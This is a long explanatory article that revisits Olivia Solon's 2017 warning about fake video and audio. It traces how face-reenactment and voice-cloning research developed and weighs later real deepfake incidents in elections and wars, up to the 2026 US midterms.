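# Olivia Solon's 2017 reporting on fake video and audio as "the future of fake news"

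## What did Olivia Solon report in 2017?

On 26 July 2017, the Guardian published *The future of fake news: don't believe everything you read, see or hear* by Olivia Solon. In it, Solon described four projects for altering video or imitating voices, and predicted that such tools would produce realistic footage of public figures saying things they had never said. She was then a senior reporter in San Francisco, covering Silicon Valley's technology companies. She later joined the technology investigations team at NBC News. Roush (2022) reported her move to Bloomberg News in *Bloomberg hires Solon for tech team in London*. In 2023, Solon covered fake audio in Slovakia's election campaign for Bloomberg.

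Synthetic media is video, images or audio that software has generated or altered to look or sound like a recording. A deepfake is synthetic media, made with machine learning, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Solon wrote before anyone had coined the word "deepfake". *DF-Captcha* (2022), a paper on stopping fake calls, traces the word to a Reddit user named "deepfakes", who at the end of 2017 was using deep learning to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Chesney and Citron extended the term to every kind of highly realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio.

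*Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) dates the precursor to deepfakes to 1997, when Bregler and colleagues published a method that automatically changed a video of a person speaking so that the person appeared to say something else. When Solon wrote in 2017, the tools had become good enough to alarm people but had no common name, though her readers did know the term "fake news".

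### The fake-news debate in July 2017

The phrase "fake news" became widely used around the US presidential election of November 2016. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021), in *Conjecturing fearful futures*, describe what followed as a moral panic over wholly fabricated news reports. They cite a BuzzFeed investigation that found that the most successful fake election stories on Facebook drew more engagement than the top stories from major news outlets. Donald Trump soon used the phrase to attack critical reporting, and scholars complained that it lumped together hoaxes, satire and honest mistakes.

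The fakes in this argument were mostly written stories, with some crude pictures. On 21 July 2017, five days before Solon's article, Nieman Lab, Harvard's site about journalism, published a roundup that included a fake live broadcast on Facebook and a study in which people did badly at spotting altered photographs. The broadcast was really a heavily edited GIF, and 93,000 people were watching it. The roundup also covered a new video from the University of Washington in which Barack Obama's mouth moved to words from a different recording. In her article, Solon discussed the Obama video and asked what would happen when such methods were used outside the laboratory.

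### The article, from start to finish

Solon opened with photo filters and Photoshop, which readers already knew, and then invented comic confessions for Trump, Hillary Clinton and Tom Cruise. She wrote that software would soon be able to make footage of such confessions.

Her first example was Face2Face, a system for facial reenactment, which means transferring one person's expressions onto another person's face in existing video. It captures the expressions with a webcam and transfers them in real time. Its developers had demonstrated it on George W. Bush, Vladimir Putin and Trump. Solon credited the software to Stanford University, which is incomplete, since Chesney and Citron also list the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. She saw Face2Face by itself as a toy for making memes and did not think it was very dangerous unless it was combined with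 a fake voice.

For fake audio, Solon described research at the University of Alabama at Birmingham on voice conversion, which changes a recording of one speaker so that it sounds like another. She reported that a few minutes of a victim's speech would let an attacker fool both human listeners and the voice-recognition systems of some banks and phones. She did not mention that the study was two years old or that it had doubters. WBHM's *UAB Research Finds Security Risks with Computer Created Voices*, a local radio report, dates the study to 2015 and adds that human listeners were right about half the time, no better than chance. It also quotes Dan Miller, a voice technology analyst, who thought the alarm was overblown and said that outside the laboratory, banks could get their systems to accept false voices less than 2 percent of the time.

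Solon next described Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up working on voice cloning, which means building a model of a person's voice from samples so that it can speak new words. The company had released samples imitating Obama, Trump and Clinton in April 2017, according to Scientific American's *Clicks, Lies and Videotape*. Solon reported the uses Lyrebird proposed, such as audiobooks in famous voices and characters in video games.

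The fourth project, Washington's Synthesizing Obama, used lip-sync synthesis, which generates mouth movements to match a separate audio track. Solon offered it as a taste of how insidious such alterations could become. According to Nieman Lab's summary, the researchers trained their system on 17 hours of Obama's weekly addresses and used only real audio for the study, though the method also gave near-perfect results with an impersonator's voice. None of the four projects, as Solon described them, joined a cloned voice to a controlled face, so the combination at the centre of her warning was still an inference.

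Solon quoted Nitesh Saxena and Mandy Jenkins, but nobody from the teams behind the two video systems. Saxena, an associate professor at Birmingham, directed the laboratory behind the voice study and so was commenting partly on the significance of the lab's own work. Jenkins worked for Storyful, which verifies videos and pictures from the public for newsrooms. Nieman Lab later gave her title as director of news.

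Solon acknowledged that faces in the videos could look distorted or unnatural and that the voices could sound robotic. She expected both problems to fade with time but didn't estimate how long that would take.

### Six claims

Solon's warning comes down to six claims. Some are hers and some belong to the people she interviewed.

1. Solon: in time the tools will reproduce a person's appearance or voice so faithfully that people may find the fraud very hard to detect.
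2. Solon: whatever their makers intend, face tools and voice tools could be combined to produce convincing false statements by public figures.
3. Solon, with support from Saxena: a doctored clip that would fail the checks of a careful newsroom could still spread on social media as grainy video and set off a political or diplomatic crisis. Her example was Trump declaring war on North Korea. Saxena's view was that people would take a figure who looked and spoke like Trump to be Trump.
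4. Saxena: private people will suffer too, from fake voice messages that seem to come from a relative and from invented recordings that defame them.
5. Solon and Jenkins: newsrooms have ways to check. Solon listed the context of a recording, meaning where it came from, who else was present and whether the weather matches the records. Jenkins added lighting and shadows, the proportions of things in the frame, and whether sound and picture are in sync.
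6. Solon: we will soon have to question everything we see and hear, as we already should with what we read.

Some of these claims are easier to get wrong than others. The second, third and fourth are mostly about what could happen, so a few well-documented cases would be enough to support them, even if such cases were rare. The first needs to be tested in experiments with listeners and viewers. The fifth can be tested by trying each check on current fakes. The sixth combines a forecast with advice, and the advice can be bad even if the forecast is good.

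Jenkins also said that people already believed false things without doctored audio or video, and that the new tools might make this worse. On that view, which is in tension with the headline, synthetic media adds to an existing problem, and its harm should be measured by how much it adds.

### What she left out, and what others were writing

Others had given similar warnings before Solon, and the phrase in her headline was already in use. In December 2016, the security expert Schneier (2016) wrote in *The Future of Faking Audio and Video* that both would become easy to fake and that he had no good solution. Boing Boing's *The future of fake news is real-time video manipulation* (2017) appeared on 31 January, six months before Solon's Guardian article. It summarised a Vanity Fair article by Nick Bilton, which discussed Face2Face alongside Adobe VoCo, a product Solon's article does not name.

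Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a speech editor, on stage in November 2016. *Breaking News*, an episode of the American public-radio programme Radiolab, replays the demonstration. The software turned a recording of the comedian Keegan-Michael Key into text. The presenter, Zeyu Jin, then typed in the name "Jordan", which Key had not said in the clip, and the software spoke it in Key's voice. According to Bilton, VoCo needed as little as 20 minutes of sample speech. This was probably the most vivid audio demonstration of the period, but reporters had reasons to be wary of it. Adobe's product manager told Radiolab that the company had shared VoCo with nobody. *Fake news, VoCo, Obama and Hillary Clinton* (2017), a note from CereProc, the Edinburgh speech company that supplied synthetic voices for the programme, called the 20-minute claim hard to verify.

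The Radiolab episode was out by 7 August 2017, the date of CereProc's note, although its online transcript is dated 2019. It is the most useful companion to Solon's article because the programme's staff tried to do what she predicted. They first attempted a joke between Bush and Obama. CereProc had built its Bush voice from about six hours of presidential addresses, but the hosts thought it sounded terrible. Two graduate students at the University of Southern California could not make the faces work either, because the chosen clip had poor lighting and too many side views of Obama. A second attempt, which used a simpler video of Obama and changed only a few words of a real speech, unsettled the people who made it. The episode supports Solon's second claim, because it shows that a determined radio team with expert help could combine face and voice in the summer of 2017. But they could do so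 only within narrow limits, and the tools were still far from general use.

The episode also casts some doubt on the fifth. Hany Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College who specialised in detecting altered images, guessed that forensic analysts could catch about 75 percent of fakes from the best counterfeiters. Solon treated verification as a matter of knowing what to look for, but Farid's difficulty was a lack of time. An image took half a day or a day to examine, and news organisations sometimes gave him 20 minutes.

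A larger omission is that Solon did not say that people caught on genuine recordings would dismiss them as fake, an advantage that Chesney and Citron later named the "liar's dividend". Her sixth claim comes close, since such denials will appeal to a public that doubts everything, but she was thinking of audiences wary of fakes. The idea was certainly available. Bilton told Radiolab that if the technology had existed when the *Access Hollywood* recording of Trump came out in 2016, Trump would have called the audio fake. He pointed out that Trump is heard but not seen for most of the recording. Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, whose Washington laboratory worked on the Obama video, was more hopeful about such doubt, expecting that people would be more sceptical of what they read and saw once they knew that fake videos existed.

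Solon's article doesn't mention sexual imagery either. All her imagined victims are people made to *say* something, whether a president or somebody's mother. Within about five months, the Reddit user's pornographic videos had given the technology its name. To a reader now, this is the article's most striking gap. Other coverage seems to have shared it, since neither the Economist nor Radiolab dwelt on sexual fakes.

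The Economist's *Fake news* (2017), published on 1 July, went further than Solon by including forecasts of when convincing fakes would arrive and discussing technical remedies. Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of a leading method for generating images, thought very plausible fake YouTube videos might be possible within three years, though others expected it to take longer. As remedies, recordings could come with data on when, where and how they were captured, and a news organisation or a camera could sign its files with a cryptographic key. Solon's checks all start from the finished clip. Some of them match what the Economist found Amnesty International already doing, such as comparing landscapes with Google Earth and weather with historical records. Amnesty was mostly catching old videos with new labels, much as Jenkins's remark would suggest.

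Solon's article includes Saxena's fourth claim, about a fake message from a relative, which the other reports largely lack. The Economist has nothing similar, and the closest Radiolab comes is a former television executive's aside about schoolchildren using the tools on each other. Otherwise, her article is a short, clear version of a warning that several reporters gave within a few months, using some of the same demonstrations.

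Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson studied 387 news stories about deepfakes published from January 2018 to July 2019, after Solon's article appeared, and found that reporters built very specific but fictional worst cases. They argue that these scenarios also served the profession by casting journalism as the defence against fabrication. Solon's imaginary declaration of war fits this description, as does her contrast between the careful newsroom and the credulous social network. They add that calling such stories a kind of science fiction does not mean the danger is unreal. The four projects in Solon's article existed, and she reported their defects; the speculative part was what people would do with them.

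## How did the demonstrations work, and what has replaced them?

To make a public figure appear to say something they never said, a forger needs a script, a copy of the person's voice and a face that moves to match. By 2017 different groups had each built part of this, and each part had limits that Solon's short article did not cover.

### Face2Face

Only one of the five makers of Face2Face, Matthias Nießner, worked at Stanford. The other four were at the two German institutions that Solon did not name. All five presented the system at a conference in 2016. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020), a version of the paper that they posted later, explains how it works.

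The system starts from a general 3D model of the human face, a mesh of about 53,000 points that changes shape when the program changes a list of numbers. Eighty numbers set the shape of the face, 80 set the colouring of the skin and 76 set the expression. Others describe the lighting, the camera and the position of the head. For each frame of video, the program looks for the numbers that make a picture of the model resemble the real frame as closely as possible. It does this by minimising a total error:

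*total error = 1 × colour error + 10 × landmark error + 0.000025 × implausibility*

The colour error is the average colour difference between the model and the frame, over all the pixels where the face is visible. The landmark error measures how far features such as the corners of the model's mouth lie from the same features in the frame, which a separate tracker has already located. Including the landmark error helps stop the search from settling on a poor fit. The implausibility term grows as the face departs from the average, so it counts against faces that hardly anybody has. The terms are in different units, so the implausibility term's small weight doesn't by itself show how much it matters.

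Before the live performance, the program spends about 20 seconds working out the permanent shape of the target's face from six frames taken together. It then tracks the target's face in the old video and the performer's face at the webcam. To transfer an expression, it measures how each small triangle of the performer's mesh has moved from its neutral position, and finds the 76 expression numbers that move the target's mesh in the same way. Copying the performer's numbers directly would lose the target's own way of smiling or frowning.

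The program takes the inside of the mouth from the target's own footage. It finds the frame whose mouth best fits the new expression, warps that mouth into place and blends it with the previous one to avoid sudden jumps. It then renders the altered face under the estimated lighting and lays it over the original picture.

Face2Face ran at about 28 frames a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card and an ordinary webcam. The targets were YouTube clips, and a single clip was enough if the person's mouth moved sufficiently in it. Hard shadows, beards and long hair caused problems. Face2Face also produces no voice, which is a more important limit for a forger, so Solon was right to treat it as fairly harmless by itself.

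### Synthesizing Obama

Face2Face needs a performer to supply the expressions, whereas the University of Washington's system needs only sound. In *Synthesizing Obama*, Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) trained a recurrent neural network to predict the shape of Obama's mouth from his voice. This kind of network learns patterns in a sequence and carries information from each moment to the next, which suits speech because the mouth's shape depends partly on its shape just before.

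The researchers used 14 of the 17 hours of footage from 300 weekly addresses for training and kept three to check the results. The program cuts the sound into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds, and the network turns these into positions for 18 points around the lips. People often open their mouths before they make a sound, so the researchers delayed the network's output by 200 milliseconds. This let the network use a little of the upcoming sound to produce each mouth shape, which greatly improved the lip-sync.

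For each predicted mouth shape, the program builds a picture of the lower face from frames in which Obama's mouth looked similar. It adjusts the timing of the target video so that his head does not move during a pause in speech, corrects the jawline and blends in the new mouth. His eyes, the rest of his head, his body and the background come from existing footage.

The need for data was the main obstacle to using the method on other people. When the researchers trained the network on three minutes, one hour, seven hours and 14 hours of video, the results improved with each increase. They expected it to be hard to train the system on someone who was not a celebrity. Ten machines also took about two weeks to prepare the 17 hours of footage, though a 66-second clip then took only three minutes on a 24-core processor. The videos sometimes gave Obama a double chin, and sounds that depend on the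 tongue, such as "th", could look wrong. The system had no model of emotion, and some viewers thought he looked too cheerful in a speech about the Orlando nightclub shooting.

The demonstration used only Obama's own words, some of them from a talk show or an interview decades earlier, and put them into video of him at the White House. In a University of Washington press release (2017), Steve Seitz said that the team had deliberately avoided putting other people's words into someone's mouth, and that you couldn't turn just anyone's voice into an Obama video.

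In the paper, the team also tried an impressionist's voice. The lip-sync still looked reasonable, although it got worse the more the voice differed from the training recordings. This result is more modest than the near-perfect one in Nieman Lab's summary. Still, it suggests that using only words Obama had really said was largely a choice, and that a good imitation of him could have supplied new ones.

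### Voices from Birmingham and Montreal

Voice conversion was one way to imitate a person's voice. In the study from Saxena's laboratory, the attacker used an off-the-shelf voice-morphing program and a few minutes of the victim's speech.

The University of Alabama at Birmingham announced that automated systems had, on average, rejected less than 10 to 20 percent of the fakes for most victims. In two online studies with about 100 people, human listeners caught the fakes only about half the time, both for celebrities (Oprah Winfrey and Morgan Freeman) and for people the listeners knew slightly.

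Both results are weaker than they sound. Opus Research's *Does Voice Morphing Trump Intelligent Authentication* (2015) objected that the team had not named the verification system it attacked. It also objected that commercial systems fail far less often, but Opus is Dan Miller's firm and Miller made the same point to WBHM, so these are not independent opinions. The announcement does not say how often listeners rejected genuine recordings, so it is hard to know how well they could tell real recordings from fake ones.

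Lyrebird, the Montreal start-up, needed less speech and no human performer. Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice* describes a neural network that first learned from hours of recordings of several speakers and then adapted to a new person from a one-minute sample, after which it could read out any sentence. Co-founder Alexandre de Brébisson explained that different voices have a lot in common, so the system did not have to learn each one from scratch. In The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice from just 1 minute* (2017), the writer imagined Trump declaring war on Canada, three months before Solon imagined him declaring war on North Korea.

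A careful listener could tell the samples were fake. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that they buzzed, sounded faintly robotic, and lacked the breaths and lip sounds of real conversation. He thought convincing real-time imitation was still a few years away.

### How VoCo made "seventeen"

Adobe's VoCo had the narrower purpose of repairing a recording by changing a word or two. *VoCo*, a paper by Jin, Mysore and colleagues published in the same month as Solon's article, gives the example of a narrator who has said "SIGGRAPH two thousand and sixteen", referring to a computer graphics conference. The editor deletes "sixteen" in the transcript and types "seventeen", a word for which the program has no suitable recording.

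Before any editing, the program lines up the recording with its transcript, sound by sound. It also picks the ready-made computer voice most similar to the narrator's and has that voice read the same transcript. This gives it examples of both voices saying the same words.

When the editor types "seventeen", the computer voice speaks the word first. This version has the right sounds but not the narrator's voice, so the program uses it as a guide and searches the narrator's recording for snippets that resemble each part of it. In the example, it takes pieces from four words. Roughly speaking, "else" can supply the opening *s*, "seventy" the middle, "want" the *t* and "seen" the ending. The program then joins the pieces and fades them into the sentence.

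Taking most of the word from "seventy" could leave an audible break, because a speech sound changes with the sounds around it. The program therefore chooses snippets by how closely they match the guide, whether they are the right length and how smoothly they join their neighbours. In another of the paper's examples, the recordings contained "purchase" several times, but always run together with the words beside it. The new "purchase" had to fit between two silences, so the program built it from "pursue", "speeches" and "this".

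VoCo needed 20 to 40 minutes of the speaker's voice. Older methods of building a custom voice typically started with about ten hours of recordings and took many more hours of annotation by hand. For the listening tests, Jin and colleagues used 40 minutes from each of four speakers, so their results apply to the upper end of the range and do not resolve CereProc's doubts about the 20-minute claim.

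In one test, people heard a sentence and had to decide whether a computer had changed a word in it. They mistook the automatic edits for original recordings 57 percent of the time for female voices and 68 percent for male voices. After someone adjusted the difficult cases by hand, these rates rose to 71 and 76 percent. The listeners knew there might be an edit, which made them harder to fool than casual listeners would be. Two audio professionals also tried to build four words by hand. They needed between 15 and 36 minutes for each word, and listeners rated the results below VoCo's.

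The method worked only for a word or a short phrase, because it took its rhythm and intonation from the computer voice, and these sounded unnatural over a longer stretch. Even so, changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Adobe never released the program.

### The parts come together

Solon's second claim was that people could combine the face tools with the voice tools. In July 2017, no single demonstration combined an invented script, a cloned voice and a matching face. Radiolab's second attempt that summer came closest, but it altered only a few words. The Obama and VoCo papers, one on faces and the other on voices, are articles 95 and 96 in the same issue of a graphics journal.

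The next advance came from outside these research groups and concerned only faces. On 11 December 2017, *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017) reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes", a name that joins "deep learning" and "fake", had pasted a film star's face onto a pornographic video. According to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, members of Reddit forums devoted to such videos had produced an easy-to-use program, FakeApp, by mid-January 2018. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) instead credits FakeApp to "deepfakes" himself. VICE's account is probably more reliable, since its reporters had tracked him down.

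The method was quite different from Face2Face's. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) describes FaceSwap, an open-source program from 2017, which trains a pair of neural networks for each of two people. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short code, and a decoder redraws the face from the code. The two pairs share one encoder but have separate decoders, so the code comes to represent what varies in both faces, such as expression, while each decoder learns one person's appearance. To put a celebrity's face on a performer, the program encodes a frame of the performer and passes the code to the celebrity's decoder, which draws the celebrity with the performer's expression.

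Face2Face changes the expression on a person's own face. A face swap keeps the performer's body and movements but replaces their face with someone else's. Mirsky and Lee point out that this makes full impersonation easier, because the forger can use a look-alike as the performer. The face-swap software did not change the voice, but anyone with a suitable computer could now run it.

A human mimic could supply the voice for a fake video. In April 2018 BuzzFeed released a video in which Obama seems to warn that enemies can make it look as though anyone is saying anything. Ball (2019) quotes the script in *What do we do when everything online is fake?*. BuzzFeed made the video with FakeApp, matching Obama's face to invented words. The actor and director Jordan Peele imitated his voice, without voice-cloning software.

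By June 2019 researchers had joined all three parts, at least on a small scale. Fried, Tewari and colleagues (2019), in *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video*, let a user type new words into the transcript of a video. Their program searches the footage for moments when the speaker's mouth made the right shapes. To turn "spider" into "fox", it combines mouth shapes from "viper" and "ox", much as VoCo built its "seventeen". In a few examples the team used VoCo to supply the sound. The methods overlap because the team included Zeyu Jin from VoCo, and Michael Zollhöfer and Christian Theobalt from Face2Face.

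People in an online study judged videos edited with Fried and colleagues' system to be real 59.6 percent of the time. The system needs about an hour of video of the speaker, according to *State of the Art on Neural Rendering* (2020), far less than the 14 hours used for the Obama project. Fried and colleagues intended the system for film and video editing, and urged users to label the results and get the performer's permission.

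A longer and more ambitious example followed within months. Axios' *In a deepfake, Nixon laments a catastrophe that wasn't* (2019) reports that a film in which Richard Nixon announces the deaths of the Apollo 11 astronauts was first shown in Amsterdam that November. Nixon's staff had prepared the speech in 1969 in case the moon landing failed, but he never delivered it. In *Why We Made This Deepfake*, Panetta and Burgund call their film a "complete deepfake" because both picture and sound are synthetic.

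By their account, this still took a lot of labour. An actor listened to thousands of short clips of Nixon and repeated each one with the same timing and intonation, until the team had two to three hours of matched recordings. The company Respeecher spent three weeks turning these into a voice model, which converted the actor's reading of the speech into Nixon's voice. Another company, Canny AI, altered the mouth in footage of Nixon's resignation broadcast. The directors had searched hours of speeches for a passage whose page turns and gestures would fit. The six-minute film took three months to make.

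### Cloning and video generation now

Since then, the amount of material needed from the target has fallen from hours to seconds. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which had trained on about 60,000 hours of English speech from thousands of people and could imitate a new speaker from a three-second recording. VALL-E applied, on a much larger scale, the principle de Brébisson described for Lyrebird, that a system that has learned many voices needs little audio of a new one.

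Video has changed more fundamentally. Google's Veo 3, announced in May 2025, generates short clips with speech and other sounds from a written prompt. OpenAI's Sora 2 followed in September 2025. It also produced picture and sound together, and users could put themselves into a scene after making one short recording of their face and voice. Users of these systems don't have to track a 3D face, find old footage with the right gestures or match a separate soundtrack to the lips. At Sora 2's launch, OpenAI said it would block videos of living public figures who had not agreed to appear. That company rule, rather than the lack of a technique as in 2017, stood in the way of using Sora 2 to fake a presidential statement.

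Solon's second claim was correct, and a full-length example appeared a little over two years later. She was also right that the makers' intentions would not determine how the technology was used. The Washington team declined to invent words for Obama, but nine months later BuzzFeed used other software to make him appear to say things he hadn't said. Her article could not convey how much skilled work the combination would take at first. In 2019 it needed research teams or specialist companies, but software now does most of that work.

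## Did fake recordings cause the harm the article described?

Solon's third claim was that even a crude fake could set off a political crisis. The fourth claim, which came from Saxena, was that private people would suffer too, for example from a fake voice message that seemed to come from their mother. Both kinds of fake have since appeared, but how much harm they did is harder to establish. Solon reported one of the most disputed cases.

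### Slovakia, September 2023

The day before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, Bloomberg's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023) described fake recordings of politicians circulating on Facebook, Instagram and Telegram. A syndicated copy credits only "Bloomberg News", but the aggregator Techmeme listed the story under Solon's name, as *Ahead of Slovakia's parliamentary elections, AI-generated deepfake videos of politicians are spreading* (2023). In the main example, a two-minute recording, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes from the Roma minority. Six years after her Guardian article, Solon wrote that such fakes had so far been "more of a playful curiosity".

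The International Press Institute, a press freedom group, later reconstructed the hoax almost hour by hour. Someone made the clip, two still photographs with a soundtrack, on the morning of 28 September, around the start of a 48-hour period in which Slovak media may not report on the election. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posted it on Telegram just after noon. It reached its largest audience after another politician, Peter Marček, posted it on Facebook at 3.05 pm. The journalist, Monika Tódová, saw it about 15 minutes later, and her newspaper called it a hoax at 3.58 pm. The police issued a warning within the next hour. ANSA (2023) reported that Šimečka dismissed it on X as "colossal, evident" nonsense. The clip could be traced only as far as a deleted Telegram channel, and a prosecutor declined to investigate.

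Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with almost 23 percent of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18. Exit polls had put Šimečka ahead, and the fake had appeared when journalists could say little about it, so commentators asked whether this was the first election that deepfakes had swung.

In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a commentary in the Harvard Misinformation Review, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) reply that other factors explain the result better. Distrustful Fico voters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government, many felt old ties to Russia, and pro-Kremlin websites had been operating for more than a decade.

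The exit polls are a weak argument because pollsters interview people who have just voted, so a recording that changed someone's vote would have changed their answer too. The size of the audience also counts against the theory. Experts told VSquare, an investigative news site, that up to 100,000 users may have seen the video. About three million people voted, so Smer's lead was roughly 150,000 votes. To produce that lead, 75,000 people, or three quarters of the estimated audience, would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. The estimate may be too low, since The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* reports that the recording also spread by chain email, with a transcript. Even so, the fake very probably did not decide which party came first, though it could have changed some votes.

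De Nadal and Jančárik don't dismiss the danger. They point out that nobody can measure how far a fake spreads through private messages, and that politicians gave this one authority by sharing it. The recording also fit what many Slovaks already suspected. VSquare cites a survey in which up to 54 percent of voters feared election fraud.

### False orders and admissions in wartime

The closest real counterpart to the declaration of war in Solon's article came on 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when hackers put a fake video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. In it, President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head looked wrong on a nearly motionless body, and the voice was too deep. The video spread on Telegram, on the Russian network VKontakte and on Western platforms. Ukrainian officials had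 warned of a possible fake surrender two weeks earlier, and Zelensky answered the same day with his own video. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the fake. Nobody has publicly proved who made it, and there are no confirmed reports of troops surrendering because of it.

In June 2023, hackers broke into broadcasts in Russian regions near Ukraine and played an address in which a fake Vladimir Putin announced martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin denied it the same day. In both cases, the real president could tell the whole country the order was false before many people had acted on it.

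During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appearing to admit the loss of two fighter jets. It drew about 700,000 views on X, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real. This did not fit Solon's contrast between careful newsrooms and gullible social media users. The video does not seem to have changed the course of the fighting, which ended in a ceasefire within days.

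### Phone calls from Biden and Rubio

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. Kramer had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, whose campaign said it knew nothing about the call. The state attorney general, who announced an investigation the day after the call, estimated that it reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people.

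Biden won the primary easily, although supporters had to write in his name. Nobody has shown how many people the call kept from voting. In response, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing restrictions on robocalls cover AI-generated voices, and fined Kramer $6 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

Other impersonators have approached officials directly. In September 2024, Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister Dmytro Kuleba. Cardin ended the call when the questions became oddly political. In June 2025, an unknown person contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, using text messages and an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice.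 The State Department found no sign that anyone was fooled. Private calls help a forger because the public can't check them, but these targets had staff who could call the real person.

### Storm-1516 and the 2026 midterms

Researchers use the name Storm-1516 for a Russian operation that stages videos with actors and pays or persuades popular accounts to share them. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how this worked in October 2026. A new account with few followers posted two videos that made a false accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen suspected bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared it too, and one video reached roughly 857,000 views in 24 hours. X then suspended the original account and one of the large ones.

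A fake video targeted the politician James Talarico in Texas, according to Jessica Brandt in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. It differed from anything in Solon's article because the synthetic person was a supposed accuser, not the politician, so viewers had no real voice or face to compare it with. Brandt says that the next morning Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim to people who asked about it. Few voters would have encountered the claim by asking a chatbot. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of US adults said they used one for information about the 2026 election. But AI Overview appears above ordinary search results, so it could reach people who had not sought out a chatbot.

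Fakes about Talarico came from the campaign of his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, as well as from Russia. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) reports that the campaign had already released a video that turned Talarico's real support for LGBTQ+ equality into a fictional sermon. Solon had imagined unnamed forgers making such fakes, rather than a Senate candidate's campaign.

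Paxton's video was part of a large increase in AI-generated political advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads. A study reported by Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, found that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

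These figures cover more than deepfakes. The count in Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), for example, includes any ad that AI tools generated or enhanced. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) mentions defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card, which are inventions but not forged speeches.

*How Talarico beat Musk's millions in Texas* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Talarico beat Paxton by 12 points. He might have won by more without the fakes, but no published study has isolated their effect. Mesa also describes a rumour that spread without synthetic media. When Talarico missed nearly two weeks of public events with flu, Paxton's campaign encouraged talk that he was in a mental health facility in Ohio. The facility denied treating him, and the story collapsed within hours.

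### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and Jenkins's remark

The hospital rumour fits Jenkins's remark that people already believed false things without doctored audio or video. Broader evidence comes from attempts to count election fakes, but the results depend heavily on what researchers decided to count.

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election". Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London looked at 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, and by May 2024 had found AI-made interference in 19. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, counted any notable use of generative AI and found at least one case in 80 percent of the 50 elections it studied from 2024. AI was present in most campaigns, but far fewer had a known attempt to interfere with the vote.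 The Turing team also compared results with polls, a method that would miss an effect of a point or two.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 election deepfakes that WIRED magazine had collected in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that someone could have made similar material cheaply without AI.

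People often make misleading media without AI, for example by slowing, cutting or mislabelling real footage. These are called cheapfakes. In May 2019, someone slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to about three quarters of its normal speed so that she seemed drunk. One copy on Facebook was viewed more than two million times. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected about 1,000 examples of misinformation about the 2024 US election and found generative AI in only about 6 percent. Kapoor and Narayanan note that cheapfakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content in that collection. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year, although Meta has an interest in a low number and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates.

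Even if there were few fakes, some could have been very persuasive. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether video is especially convincing by showing people invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren as deepfake video, audio or text. The video was no more convincing than the audio or text. This supports Jenkins, at least for a well-known politician about whom most people already have an opinion. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks Storm-1516, made a similar point about the operation's aims. He told NPR that it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, "but what you can do is reinforce beliefs."

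Solon's third claim has therefore held up only in part. Crude fakes do spread widely, and newsrooms sometimes spread them too. But in more than nine years, no deepfake of a leader is known to have started a diplomatic crisis or changed the winner of a national election. The best-known targets could answer quickly, and people who doubted a clip could look for other evidence, but private people who are targeted usually have neither advantage.

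### Fake relatives and a framed principal

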